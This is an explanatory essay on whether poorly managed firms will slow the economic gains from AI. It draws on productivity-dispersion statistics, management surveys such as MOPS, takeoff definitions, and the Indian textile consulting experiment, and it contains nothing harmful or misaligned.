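# Differences in management quality between firms and the speed of economic change from AI

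## Why differences between firms matter for the economic effects of AI

Firms in the same industry differ in how much they produce from the same workers, machines and materials. These differences are large and tend to last, and economists attribute part of them to management. They matter for the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system adds to an economy's output only once an organisation uses it, and organisations vary in how well they do so. Badly managed firms might therefore hold back the growth that AI makes possible, or they might lose their customers to firms that use it better.

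Suppose two haulage companies of similar size buy the same AI system at the same price. It can plan routes, quote for jobs and answer customers' messages. The first company has complete records of where its lorries went, how long each customer took to unload and which deliveries were late. Its managers review those records every week, and within a few months they let the system assign most jobs and move two dispatchers to other work. At the second company, only the drivers know how long unloading takes. The dispatchers use the AI to write emails but still assign lorries as they always did, and nobody checks whether anything has improved. A year later, the first company moves more freight with the same fleet, while the second moves about as much as before and also has to pay for the system.

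Management is the obvious explanation, but the first company may also have denser routes, more skilled dispatchers, better luck, or something else that makes the AI more useful. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the consulting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant to its own archive of past software migrations. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant from the software company SAP, but they can't buy the archive. Slow work on one task can also delay faster work on another. As Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for code reviews and sits in meetings. Someone has to notice the wait and remove it, which is again a matter of management.

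### Productivity and its dispersion

Labour productivity is output or value added per worker or per hour worked. Value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs combined, which are labour, capital and materials. When TFP is calculated from value added, the inputs are only labour and capital, because value added already excludes materials.

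| Haulier | Workers | Capital | Value added | Value added per worker | TFP (Birch = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | $8m | $12m | $120,000 | 1.0 |
| Birch | 100 | $1m | $6m | $60,000 | 1.0 |
| Cedar | 100 | $1m | $9m | $90,000 | 1.5 |

To combine the inputs, economists give each a weight, often based on its share of costs. With a weight of one third on capital and two thirds on labour, TFP is value added divided by (capital^1/3 × labour^2/3). Alder has eight times Birch's capital, which doubles its combined input because the cube root of eight is two. Its output is also twice Birch's, so the lorries fully explain why its workers look far more productive. Cedar produces 50% more than Birch with exactly the same inputs, which is the kind of gap that management might explain.

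Productivity dispersion is the spread of productivity across the firms or plants in one industry. The usual measure is productivity at the 90th percentile divided by productivity at the 10th. Many economists instead report the difference in natural logarithms, where a gap of 0.69 means a ratio of e^0.69, or about two to one. The gap in total factor productivity (TFP) in a typical American manufacturing industry is about that size.

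Total factor productivity (TFP) is an imperfect measure of efficiency, and this affects every finding that relies on it. It is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, and Chad Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, calls it in some ways "a measure of our ignorance". Business data usually record revenue rather than physical quantities, so a haulier can look efficient because it has no local rival and charges more. Inputs that nobody measures, such as the skill of the drivers, also show up as productivity.

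### Management practices and complementary investment

Economists who survey management measure structured management practices, a narrower concept than management in the everyday sense. These practices are regular monitoring, target setting, and rewards and promotion based on performance. The U.S. Census Bureau (2017) treats practices as more structured when they are more explicit, formal, frequent or specific. It scores each of 16 survey questions from zero to one and averages them to get an establishment's management score. Other surveys use different scales, so scores from different surveys are not directly comparable.

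In some of the best-known surveys of management quality, plant managers answer questions about day-to-day operations but not about the strategic choices that executives make. A low score therefore reflects a firm's routines. Reorganising a company around AI is a strategic choice, so a firm could score well and still reorganise badly, or score badly and have a founder who does it well.

Complementary investment is the spending on reorganisation, training, data and processes that a technology needs before it produces a benefit. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, Syverson argued that companies cannot benefit from AI simply by plugging it in. Such investment also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose Cedar takes ten of its 100 workers off their normal jobs for a year to redesign dispatch around AI. Value added falls from $9m to $8.1m,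 and value added per worker from $90,000 to $81,000. Standard accounts record the wages as a cost but do not record the new dispatch process as an asset, so Cedar can look less productive that year than a firm that made no changes. Later, the redesign raises value added to $10.8m. Measured TFP then overstates efficiency, because the unrecorded asset is helping to produce the output. Economists call this fall and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

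### Access, use and reorganisation

The second haulier had access to AI and its staff used the system every day, but the firm had not reorganised anything. Discussions of AI adoption often fail to distinguish between access, use and reorganisation, though a figure for one is little guide to the others. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyse usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the product OpenAI sells to organisations. They argue that access alone does not change production, and that firms must also find valuable uses for the tool, get workers to adopt it and fit it into existing workflows.

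*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a firm uses AI at all, which business functions use it, and which tasks workers do with it. Measured rates of AI use can therefore vary widely with the wording of the survey question. Castellacci notes that far fewer American firms report using AI to produce goods or services than report using it in any business function.

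Reorganisation is harder to see from outside because much of it is working out what to do. Castellacci uses the term "co-invention" for new applications that a firm builds from technology it did not develop. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on start-ups, calls the search for where and how AI creates value inside a firm the "mapping problem". According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm in the experiment received access to AI models and technical training, but only a randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work.

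### The argument in four links

The case for expecting badly managed firms to slow the economic effects of AI runs as follows:

1. Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, and the differences persist.
2. Management is one cause of the differences.
3. AI pays off less, or later, where management is poor.
4. Competition replaces poorly managed firms slowly.

All four have to hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

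The claim that firms differ would fail if the gaps were mostly measurement errors, for instance if Cedar's apparent lead over Birch came from high local prices. It would also fail if the gaps closed by themselves. If this year's laggards (firms well below the best in their industry) often became next year's leaders, no lasting group of poor performers would slow the economic effects of AI.

Good management could be correlated with productivity without causing it. A profitable firm can afford staff to run appraisals and update performance charts. Syverson raises another possibility, that consultants recommend whatever practices they see at successful firms, while some other factor produces both the success and the practices. The correlation would no longer hold if firms improved their management without becoming more productive.

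The third claim does not follow from the second. Suppose Cedar, the well-managed haulier, has value added of $90,000 per worker, and Birch, the badly managed one, has $60,000. If AI raises both by 20 per cent, they reach $108,000 and $72,000. Birch is still a third below Cedar, but their combined value added has also grown by 20 per cent, so Birch's bad management has not slowed growth. It would do so only if Birch gained less, say 5 per cent, or gained its 20 per cent years later.

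There are reasons to expect better-managed firms to gain more from AI. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School suggested in May 2026 that firms that continuously improve how they work learn more from a pilot project. Indicators and targets help departments agree on priorities, and good employment practices build the skills to spot uses for AI. But AI might also do some of the managing. If an AI system detects late deliveries and reschedules the lorries, firms where nobody does this now stand to gain the most, and better management would no longer predict larger gains from AI.

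A simple model by Syverson shows why firms with different productivity can survive in the same industry. A firm's profit is R(A, L, D) − wL − f, where R is revenue, w is the wage and f is a fixed cost. Revenue depends on the firm's productivity A, its number of workers L and the state of the industry D (prices, demand, rivals). Profit rises with productivity, so firms below the break-even level of A leave. The most productive firm does not take the whole market, because its costs rise as it expands or because customers see its product as different from its rivals'. Foster, Grim and colleagues list frictions in adjustment as another reason.

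When rivals improve, the break-even level rises. Say Birch has $6m of value added and pays $5m in wages and $0.7m a year for lorries and premises, leaving a profit of $0.3m. If Cedar's lower rates cut Birch's value added to $5.4m, Birch loses $0.3m. But $5.4m still covers the wages, and an owner who has already paid for the lorries can carry on until they wear out. The model describes where an industry ends up but not how long it takes to get there, which is what the whole dispute about AI concerns. If customers and workers move to better firms quickly, the fourth link fails and the other three hardly matter.

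### The counter-argument

How fast lagging firms lose customers depends on how far behind they are, and if AI raises output less under poor management, it pushes poorly managed firms further behind. If AI raises output per worker by 20 per cent at Cedar and 5 per cent at Birch, Cedar's output per worker goes from 1.5 times Birch's to about 1.7 times. If AI triples Cedar's output per worker while Birch still gains 5 per cent, the ratio passes four, and Cedar can charge prices at which Birch cannot pay its drivers. So the stronger the evidence that AI helps well-managed firms more, the weaker the case that competition will leave bad management in place.

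A short version of this argument appears in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour that responds to an analysis by the trading firm Citadel Securities. Citadel's analysts argued that AI may accelerate its own improvement while adoption follows the usual S-curve, slow at first and again at the end, because integration is costly. The blogger agrees that existing institutions change slowly, but asks whether firms that fall far enough behind would be driven out, especially if new firms can overtake them. AI-native firms don't need to reorganise because their work has been organised around AI since their founding.

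If ten hauliers in a hundred use AI well, adoption is 10 per cent of firms. But if those ten carry 60 per cent of the freight, the figure that matters for national output is 60 per cent.

This is a serious objection, and the case for slow diffusion holds only where large gaps between firms fail to move customers quickly. Customers might move slowly because Cedar needs lorries, drivers and depots to serve them, and software supplies none of these. Birch's customers may also be under contract. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, mentions legacy institutions that have already paid their fixed costs and raised high barriers to entry. Economists call the movement of workers, capital and sales between firms reallocation, and its speed has to be measured.

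A widening gap between firms could be a lasting drag on growth or a temporary stage before the weaker firms leave the market, and the two look alike at first. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) build on a hypothesis that a period of innovation begins with a surge of start-ups. Under this hypothesis, experimentation then widens the differences in productivity between firms, possibly while productivity growth falls, before a shakeout narrows the differences and raises growth. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models a related path, in which large early users of AI gain market share and then lose some of it to smaller firms that adopt AI later.

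### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

Writers use "takeoff" for two different things. A capability takeoff is a rapid acceleration in what AI systems can do, driven by the use of AI in AI research. An economic takeoff is a rapid acceleration in economic growth caused by AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two well-known definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by economic output, and calls it slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition involves growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years.

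AI capabilities and their adoption by firms can advance at different rates. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which would be a major research result that few companies could afford to use. Firms everywhere might also quickly adopt systems that had improved only modestly. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and workflows, and both from when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They also report the view that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own deployment, in which case past delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

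Management in ordinary firms affects the economic takeoff. It has little effect on the research that would drive a capability takeoff, which a small number of AI developers do, except through those developers' funding. They pay for computing partly with revenue from sales or with money from investors who hope for future sales, and both could shrink in time if customers are slow to adopt AI.

### What each kind of evidence can show

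Business censuses and management surveys covering thousands of firms can show how wide the productivity gaps are, how long they last and which practices accompany high productivity. On their own, they seldom establish whether those practices raise productivity. Experiments that improve management in randomly chosen firms can establish this for the firms that took part, but those firms may not resemble the rest of the economy.

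Records of AI use are detailed and don't rely on people's memory, but Chatterji and colleagues caution that theirs cover one company's product and do not measure finished work, productivity or changes in routines. Surveys can link AI use to management without showing what causes the link. Luis Garicano concedes this about the work of Blandin, Deming and colleagues (2026) on AI adoption in Europe and the United States, in Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, though he finds the management explanation persuasive. Experiments that assign AI at random can show what it causes, but many measure single tasks over short periods, and time saved on one task can be lost waiting for the next.

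Histories of earlier technologies follow the whole course of adoption over decades, but there are few cases, and AI may help managers reorganize their firms to use it, which the electric motor could not do. Statistics on reallocation show how fast sales and workers have moved between firms in the past, but AI may create larger productivity gaps between firms than those that drove these past shifts.

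Reports from businesses are the most current evidence, but they are the least representative because companies choose what to announce. Economists who worked on the American management survey warned on VoxEU that case studies and small samples do not generalise to the broader economy. Economic models can combine all four links to show what they imply for growth, but modellers have to assume how fast adoption and reallocation happen, and the forecast can depend heavily on those assumptions.

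## Measured gaps in productivity and management

### The size of the gaps

In a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity (TFP) makes almost twice as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson puts the ratio at 1.92, from an average log gap of 0.651. The log gap has a standard deviation of 0.173 across industries, so an industry one standard deviation above the average has a ratio of about 2.3. Syverson also cites Hsieh and Klenow (2009), who found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

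The newest American figures come from an experimental series that covers 86 manufacturing industries up to 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, which the Bureau compiles with the Census Bureau, reports the gap between plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, who are closer together than Syverson's pair. Converted from logarithms into ratios, the figures for the average industry are:

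| Ratio of 75th to 25th percentile plant | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, every plant counted equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours worked | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| TFP, every plant counted equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, plants weighted by inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |

Cedar, the haulier with a 50 per cent lead over Birch, would not stand out in these data. Log productivity roughly follows a bell curve, so a TFP ratio of 1.70 between the quartiles implies one of about 2.7 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. That is well above Syverson's 1.92, but much of the difference may come from how the statisticians define industries. Syverson used a classification that splits manufacturing into several hundred industries, and broader industries contain plants that are less alike.

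The beverage industry, for example, includes soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits. Its TFP ratio between the quartiles reached 3.3 in 2000 before falling to 1.8 in 2021, while the ratio in vehicle bodies and trailers never went much above 1.5. Management is unlikely to explain the whole difference between an ice plant and a distillery. Despite the wider gaps, TFP in beverages rose by 23 per cent between 1987 and 2021, against 2 per cent in vehicle bodies and trailers. Two industries are too few to establish a pattern, but they give a reason not to read dispersion directly as lost growth.

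Gaps have widened since 1987. The size-weighted ratio grew by a fifth for output per hour but by only 3 per cent for TFP, so most of the widening in output per hour probably reflects differences in how much machinery and material plants use per hour of work, rather than how well they use it. Output per hour in these statistics includes the value of bought-in parts, so a plant that assembles parts made elsewhere can look more productive than one that makes its own. Year-to-year changes mean little because the sample of plants rotates. For example, the unweighted ratio for output per hour fell from 2.7 in 2018 to 2.3 in 2019, then rose to 2.6 in 2020.

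Evidence from outside the American censuses also suggests that leading firms have pulled further ahead of others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) cites research by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found a growing gap between the most productive firms and the average firm in the same industry. Profit margins have also diverged, and a small number of "superstar" firms have gained market share. None of this identifies management as the reason, because a gap can also grow when the leaders speed up while other firms are managed just as well as before.

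Almost all the detailed figures are for factories, while much of the early use of AI is in offices. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* now include retail, but only for every fifth year from 1987 to 2017 and only for output per hour. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, who developed the retail figures, write in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* that dispersion may reflect market structure, production technology and obstacles to reallocation, among other factors.

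### Prices, quality and errors

Syverson concludes that revenue-based figures tend to understate differences in physical efficiency between plants. High local prices can make a plant look efficient, but where researchers can measure quantities, they find larger gaps than the revenue figures show, because efficient plants tend to sell at lower prices. Those lower prices hold down their revenue relative to their physical output.

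Measuring output by quantity also has a weakness, because it ignores quality. A plant that makes many flimsy boxes looks more efficient than one that makes fewer good ones. Revenue captures the difference if customers pay more for the better boxes. Neither measure is right for every industry, and researchers seldom have enough detail to tell whether customers pay a high price for quality or because they have no other supplier.

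Inputs are also hard to measure, especially capital. Researchers often have only the book value that accountants assign to a company's equipment. Suppose Birch's accountant has written its lorries down to half their real value. With a weight of one third on capital, Birch's measured TFP is then 26 per cent too high, because the cube root of two is 1.26. Labour is hard to measure too, because a headcount gives the same weight to an experienced mechanic and a trainee. Some researchers use the wage bill instead, assuming that better workers earn more.

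Random errors like these widen the measured gap, because they put some plants at the top or bottom of the ranking by mistake. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) cites two estimates that about half of the variation in firms' measured TFP is error. If error also makes up half of the variance among Syverson's plants, the true 90–10 ratio is about 1.6 instead of 1.92, which is still a large difference between businesses in the same line of work. Errors alone also could not explain why productivity predicts whether a business later survives and grows. In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson calls productivity one of the best predictors of both.

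### How long the gaps last

A plant's TFP predicts its TFP a year later well, but its TFP ten years later poorly. Researchers usually estimate this persistence by regressing current TFP on TFP a year earlier. Syverson reports coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8 from such studies, including his own with Foster and Haltiwanger (2008). On these figures, a plant 30 per cent above its industry's average would be roughly 18 to 24 per cent above it a year later. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, 2 to 10 of the original 30 points would remain after five years.

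Economists call these gaps persistent because they last far longer than chance would produce. This persistence gives weaker support to the argument about AI, because at these rates half of a typical lead or deficit disappears within about one and a half to three years. A firm that is behind when an AI system comes out may be average by the time its rivals have finished reorganising.

The simple calculation probably understates how long the differences last. A plant's productivity is likely to have a lasting part, such as its location or the habits of its managers, and a temporary part, such as a lost contract. If a fifth of the variance is permanent and the rest fades with a yearly coefficient of 0.6, the overall coefficient after one year is 0.68, in line with the estimates. After five years it is 0.26, against 0.15 if everything faded at the first year's rate, and it never falls below 0.2.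 One-year regressions can't be used to distinguish these two cases, because the coefficient is 0.68 in both.

Measurement errors that are new each year also make plants look less stable than they are. If such errors made up half of the measured variance, the coefficient could not be higher than 0.5. A coefficient of 0.6 means they make up at most 40 per cent of the variance, and a coefficient of 0.8 means at most 20 per cent. Any error beyond that must last from year to year, as it would if a company's books undervalued its lorries for a decade. Lasting errors therefore probably account for some of the measured persistence.

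The evidence supports a moderate version of the argument's first step. The gaps between firms are real and last for years, but the evidence on productivity alone does not establish that the same firms stay behind permanently.

### How surveys score management

Bloom and Van Reenen introduced the World Management Survey in 2007. An interviewer telephones a plant manager and asks open questions, such as how the plant tracks its performance, then presses for examples until the answer can be graded from one to five on a written scale. The manager doesn't know that the interviewer is keeping score, which makes it harder to give whatever answer sounds best. The interviewer doesn't know how well the company is doing, which stops them from giving successful companies higher grades because of their success.

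The US Census Bureau could not interview tens of thousands of managers this way, so its Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS) uses multiple-choice questions on similar topics. One question is how often the plant tracked its performance indicators. "Never" scores zero, "hourly or more frequently" scores one, and the other answers fall in between. Another is how the plant promoted its managers, with answers ranging from mainly on factors such as tenure or family connections (the lowest score) to solely on performance and ability (the highest). Moving one of the 16 questions from the bottom answer to the top raises a plant's management score by 0.0625.

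Respondents can embellish their answers more easily on a form than in an interview. Bloom and colleagues checked for this by looking at plants where the same person answered both waves of the survey. A manager who always exaggerates should do so equally both times, which would leave the change in the score accurate. The link between changes in score and changes in productivity was similar in these plants and in the full sample, so differences in respondents' habits probably don't explain it.

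In 2010 the Census Bureau mistakenly sent reminder letters to some plants that had already completed its management survey, and in about 500 of them a second person filled in the form, for example the financial controller after the plant manager. This allowed Bloom and colleagues to test the survey's reliability. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.55, so errors make up about 45 per cent of the variation in the scores. Repeat telephone interviews for the World Management Survey had earlier given a figure of 49 per cent. The cheaper form is therefore about as reliable as the interview, but neither is very reliable for a single plant. In a large sample, this noise tends to obscure real relationships rather than create false ones. When Bloom and colleagues used one manager's answers to correct for errors in the other's, the association between management and productivity roughly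 doubled.

### Differences between plants, and within firms

MOPS reached around 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. The law required plants to respond, and more than 70 per cent did each time. This makes the survey far more representative than earlier studies, which mostly relied on volunteers or a few large companies. The average score was 0.615. About 18 per cent of plants scored at least 0.75, while 27 per cent scored below 0.5, which Bloom and colleagues describe as adopting less than half of the practices. Larger plants score higher. Plants at the 25th percentile of scores average about 50 employees, and those at the 75th percentile about 120.

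Two plants with the same owner can also be run very differently. After removing estimated measurement error, Bloom and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of the variation in management scores among multi-plant firms to the firm and 42 per cent to differences between plants of the same firm. The firm accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in firms with only two plants and about 35 per cent in those with 150 or more.

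Much of the variation within firms arises because big companies operate in many industries and places. Once Bloom and colleagues allow for industry and location, the share of variation that lies within firms drops from 42 to 19 per cent. That is still a fair amount, and it can't come from the chief executive or the owners, who are the same for every plant in a firm.

The phrase "badly managed firms" is therefore slightly misleading in the argument about AI, because a large manufacturer may use a new system well in one plant and badly in another. A survey that records the company as an adopter will miss this difference. A head office can in principle correct the weak plant without waiting for competition to do so, but a new owner seems to need at least three years to change a plant's management practices significantly. Headquarters can also close a weak plant and move its work elsewhere. Consistent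 with this, Bloom and colleagues find that low management scores predict closure more strongly when they compare plants of the same firm than when they compare all plants.

### How much of the productivity gap goes with management

The link between management and productivity depends heavily on which plants one compares. A standard deviation in the management score is 0.172, or a little under three of the 16 questions moved from the bottom answer to the top. Bloom and colleagues provide estimates from which one can work out how much more output per worker goes with a difference of that size:

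| Comparison | Difference in output per worker |
|---|---|
| All plants, no adjustments | 26% |
| Plants in the same industry, adjusted for capital, materials, size and education | 3.7% |
| Plants of the same firm in the same year, with the same adjustments | 1.3% |
| The same plant in 2010 and 2015, with the same adjustments | 1.4% |

The figure falls from 26 to 3.7 per cent mostly because high-scoring plants are in more productive industries and give their workers more equipment and materials. It is debatable whether to count the equipment as part of the effect, since a well-run plant may find it easier to get money for new machines. The two lowest figures are the least affected by hidden differences between firms or plants, but the most affected by errors in the scores. A plant rarely changes much in five years, so much of the change in its score comes from a different manager answering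 the survey differently.

Bloom and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in value added per worker between whole firms is associated with the gap in management. They multiplied the association between management scores and value added per worker by the difference in scores between the 90th and 10th percentile firms, then divided by the difference in log productivity between the 90th and 10th percentiles. By this measure, management is associated with 22 per cent of the productivity gap. The same calculation gives 22 per cent for research and development spending, 16 per cent for the share of employees with a college degree and 12 per cent for information technology. These shares overlap because the same firms often have several of the advantages. When all four are included in one regression, they account for 44 per cent together, and management's share falls to about 15 per cent.

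The 22 per cent is the ratio of one spread to another, not a measure of how well a firm's score predicts its productivity. Many low-scoring firms are more productive than many high-scoring ones. The correlation between score and productivity in these data is about 0.19, so the score accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in productivity, or perhaps 7 per cent after a rough correction for errors in the score.

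Differences in measured management leave 78 per cent of the spread in productivity unexplained, or 56 per cent after adding research, skills and technology. Some of that is error in the productivity figures. Some may be management that the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as whether the company makes the right product. The rest presumably comes from things like location, reputation, the age of the machines and luck.

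Productivity is therefore a weak stand-in for management quality in forecasts about AI. A forecaster who assumes that the least productive fifth of firms will be too badly run to use AI is including many that are unproductive for other reasons. AI may help some of these firms more than it helps the most productive ones. A firm that is behind because it can't hire good engineers, for example, could gain more from a system that does some of the engineering.

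None of these comparisons establishes that management causes the difference. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and cite randomised trials in India and Mexico as causal evidence.

### Why some plants are better managed

Structured practices are mostly common knowledge among consultants and cost little compared with new machinery, yet a quarter of American factories lack half of them. One reason may be that managers don't know they have a problem. Managers in the World Management Survey also rate their own firm's management from one to ten, and their ratings have almost no relation to the interviewers' scores. When two senior people fill out the MOPS form for the same plant, they often disagree about plain facts of what the plant does. A manager who believes that performance reviews already work won't spend a year fixing them, and may be equally satisfied with an AI system that nobody has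 checked.

Good management practices can spread between neighbouring plants. Bloom and colleagues compared counties that won a large new plant, usually owned by a multinational, with the runners-up. Counties that compete for the same plant tend to be similar, so the runner-up shows roughly what would have happened in the winning county without the plant. Management scores at existing plants rose by 0.018 more in the winning counties than in the losing ones. Nearly all of the gain was in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry, where scores rose by 0.031, and there was no detectable gain in other industries. Trade links between the industries made little difference to management, which suggests that the practices spread through people who know how to use them.

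The effect of a new plant peaked after three to four years. A rise of 0.031 in the score is about half of one question out of 16, yet TFP at the closely connected plants rose by about 7 per cent, roughly ten times what the ordinary link between score and productivity would predict. Errors in the scores would explain some of the discrepancy but not most of it. The 16 practices alone therefore can't explain the increase in TFP. Either the scores capture only a small part of what the plants learned, or the newcomers brought other advantages.

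Labour law also affects management practices. Right-to-work laws forbid contracts that make workers join a union or pay union fees, and unions often oppose tying pay, promotion and dismissal to a manager's judgment. After Michigan and Indiana passed such laws in 2012, plants there scored 0.013 higher on incentives compared with plants in neighbouring states. Their scores for monitoring and targets didn't change. Plants on either side of state borders differ in a similar way. Bloom and colleagues detected no significant change in TFP, but the overall management score rose by only 0.006, so the expected gain in TFP was around a tenth of a per cent, far too small to detect in this comparison.

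Of the possible causes of better management, competition would be the most useful for forecasting AI's economic effects, since AI may itself increase competition. In an earlier version of their study, Bloom and colleagues found higher management scores where competition was stronger and people were better educated. In their 2007 interviews, Bloom and Van Reenen also found that bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that handed control to the eldest son. A rival that uses AI well could therefore lead surviving firms to improve their management, as well as take customers from the rest. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, but the other changes in management described here took years.

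### Is structured management good management?

The scoring assumes a view of good management taken partly from lean manufacturing, the approach to continuous improvement that Toyota made famous. Firms score higher, for example, if they track indicators more often. Hourly tracking makes sense in a bottling plant but might only waste engineers' time in a workshop that builds one turbine a month. A small firm whose owner walks the floor every day may need few formal targets, and bonuses can push people towards whatever the company measures. If the best practices depend on the business, a low score may reflect a sensible choice.

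Bloom and colleagues find that, among plants in the same industry, a management score one standard deviation higher is associated with an operating profit margin about 1.6 percentage points higher, after the usual adjustments. Between plants of the same firm in the same year, the difference is about 0.9 points. Profit is a useful test because practices that only produced paperwork would add costs without bringing in money.

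Survival is an even better test of the management score, because the score comes before the outcome. Of the plants surveyed in 2010, 11.8 per cent had closed by the end of 2015. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher in 2010 were 3.1 percentage points less likely to close, a difference of about a quarter of the average closure rate, and their employment grew 7 per cent faster. The 2010 scores still helped predict which plants would close between 2014 and 2015, so whatever they measure lasts for some years. They also predicted closure among plants that were equally productive in 2010, and were slightly better predictors than productivity, although neither explains much of the variation in closures.

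These results could partly reflect successful plants adopting more structured management, since a plant with full order books can better afford it and is also less likely to close. Comparing plants with the same initial productivity weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because owners may know about future orders that don't yet show up in output.

The objection is stronger as a claim about particular kinds of business. Bloom and colleagues estimated the link between management and productivity separately in 86 industries. It was positive in all of them, but its strength varied more than chance would explain. Their method pulls unusual estimates towards the average, which makes a weak or negative industry harder to spot. The link was stronger in industries with a lot of research or patenting. They had checked whether it was weaker there, since too much attention to efficiency might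 stifle creativity.

Low management scores were about twice as strongly linked to closure among plants up to five years old as among those over 20 years old. Most market selection happens among young plants, so badly managed ones tend to close early. Old plants with low scores have often survived because of another advantage, perhaps a good site, a loyal customer or a product that suits an informal way of working. A low score is therefore a less certain sign of weakness in an old plant, and these plants may have more time to adopt AI than the average figures suggest.

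The evidence has a bigger gap for offices and service companies. The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS) covers production targets in factories, so its results cannot show whether the same practices make a law firm or a software company more profitable.

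## Experiments that improved management in existing firms

Experiments can test whether good management makes firms productive. Surveys can't settle this, because productive firms may simply be able to afford better management. In an experiment, firms are chosen at random to receive help with management, so those that were already doing well should be split about equally between the firms that get help and those that don't. Any later gap in productivity is then due to either the help or luck. Few such trials exist because somebody has to pay for the consultants, and the best-known one covers only 17 firms.

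### The Indian textile experiment

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India and compared them with a control group. According to *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), the firms wove cotton fabric near Mumbai, had been in business for 20 years on average, and employed about 270 people each, which would put them among the largest 1 per cent of US manufacturers by employment. In every firm, all the directors belonged to one family.

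The plants recorded a lot of information, often on paper, but used little of it. Before the trial, 93 per cent of the plants that later received help wrote down defects in their cloth. Only 29 per cent looked at those records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of analysing and acting on them.

A team of up to six people from a leading international consultancy did the work. The consultants spent a month assessing each plant in both groups, then gave its managers detailed recommendations. In the treatment plants only, a consultant worked with the managers for another four months to put the recommendations into practice. Because the control plants also received recommendations, the measured gains probably understate the combined effect of the advice and the help.

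The recommendations came from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices cover factory operations, quality, inventory, staff, and sales and orders. Each plant's score was the share of the 38 it had in place. About a year after the work began, scores had risen by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 in the control plants. The average score of more than 100 other plants around Mumbai, which were not part of the project, did not change between 2008 and 2011.

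Output rose by 9.4 per cent in the treatment firms relative to the control firms, and total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 16.6 per cent. TFP rose more than output because the firms also used fewer inputs. They held less stock and needed less labour to mend faulty cloth. The two figures imply that combined inputs fell by about 6 per cent. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, defects fell by about a third and inventories by about a sixth. Looms also stood idle less often, because the plants maintained them routinely and kept track of breakdowns.

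This is good evidence that better management raises productivity and is not just correlated with it. The gain is much smaller than the productivity gaps between plants, though. In logarithms, a gain of 16.6 per cent is about a quarter of the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile plants in a typical American industry, and about a tenth of the gap of more than five to one that Hsieh and Klenow found in India. The treatment plants still lacked 40 per cent of the practices at the end, so adopting more of them might have raised productivity further, but the gain would have had to be many times larger to close the Indian gap.

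Seventeen firms is also a very small sample, and the usual formulas for statistical significance assume a large one. Bloom and colleagues therefore added permutation tests for the effect on management practices. These tests reshuffle the labels "treatment" and "control" many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. The effect was statistically significant in these tests too.

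The consultants charged about half their normal rates, or $75,000 for each treatment plant and $20,000 for each control plant. They estimated that a paying client would have spent about $250,000, though doubling the discounted fee gives only $150,000. Bloom and colleagues put the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year, roughly equal to the plants' previous profit. Even at $250,000, the work would have paid for itself in about nine months.

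### Eight years later

Consultants at the global firm where two of the researchers had once worked commonly believed that such improvements last about three years. In January 2017 the researchers went back to Mumbai with the consulting firm they had used before, and all 17 companies agreed to take part again.

| Share of the 38 practices in place | Before the trial | End of the first study | 2017 |
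|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that received advice and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants that received advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants, which had received help, lost 40 per cent of their original gain, or about 6 per cent a year. The control plants, which had received only advice, lost two thirds, or about 13 per cent a year. At those rates, half the gain disappears in roughly 11 years in the treatment plants and five in the control plants. By 2017, the treatment plants were still 21 percentage points above where they started, while the control plants were only four points above.

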